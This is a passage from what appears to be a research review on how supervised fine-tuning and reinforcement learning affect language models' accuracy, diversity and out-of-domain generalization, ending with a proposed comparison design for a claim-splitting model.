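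Too much SFT can undo this benefit. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares a model after moderate and excessive SFT. Single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 was nearly the same, at 15.2% and 15.8%, but the extra accuracy from repeated attempts fell from 15.3 to 11.2 points, and token entropy fell from 0.184 to 0.024. The length of reinforcement learning also matters. If Wei and colleagues had stopped at step 70, they would have judged their warm start a success.

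The results conflict most sharply on mathematics, which reinforcement learning on instructions harmed in the experiments of Wei and colleagues but not in those of Dash and colleagues. The models' earlier training may explain the difference. The type of verifier is an unlikely reason, because Command R7B also kept its mathematics scores with fixed rules. Before reinforcement learning, Command R7B had already undergone SFT on mathematics and code from Cohere's recipe for reasoning models, while the Qwen models had no comparable SFT stage in these experiments. This extensive training may have protected Command R7B in a way that SFT on 50 examples could not. Neither group tested this directly.

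The comparison also depends on how far the test data is from the training data. Sagtani and Garg's out-of-domain tasks used new wording and variants of familiar faults, so what the model had imitated still applied. The large losses in *Retaining by Doing* appeared on entirely different tasks. Differences in topic don't fully predict the loss, though, because accuracy fell to zero when Barzdukas and colleagues changed only a label. The result depends on whether the model has learned to behave differently on the new data.

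For the claim splitter, a fair comparison would use the same learned verifier and stop each method at the same in-domain score. One version could imitate the teacher's splits. Another could imitate its own best splits, collected again at each pass. A third could use reinforcement learning alone. Testing all three on new biographies, new topics and longer answers would show whether the source of the training examples or the test data's distance from them matters more.
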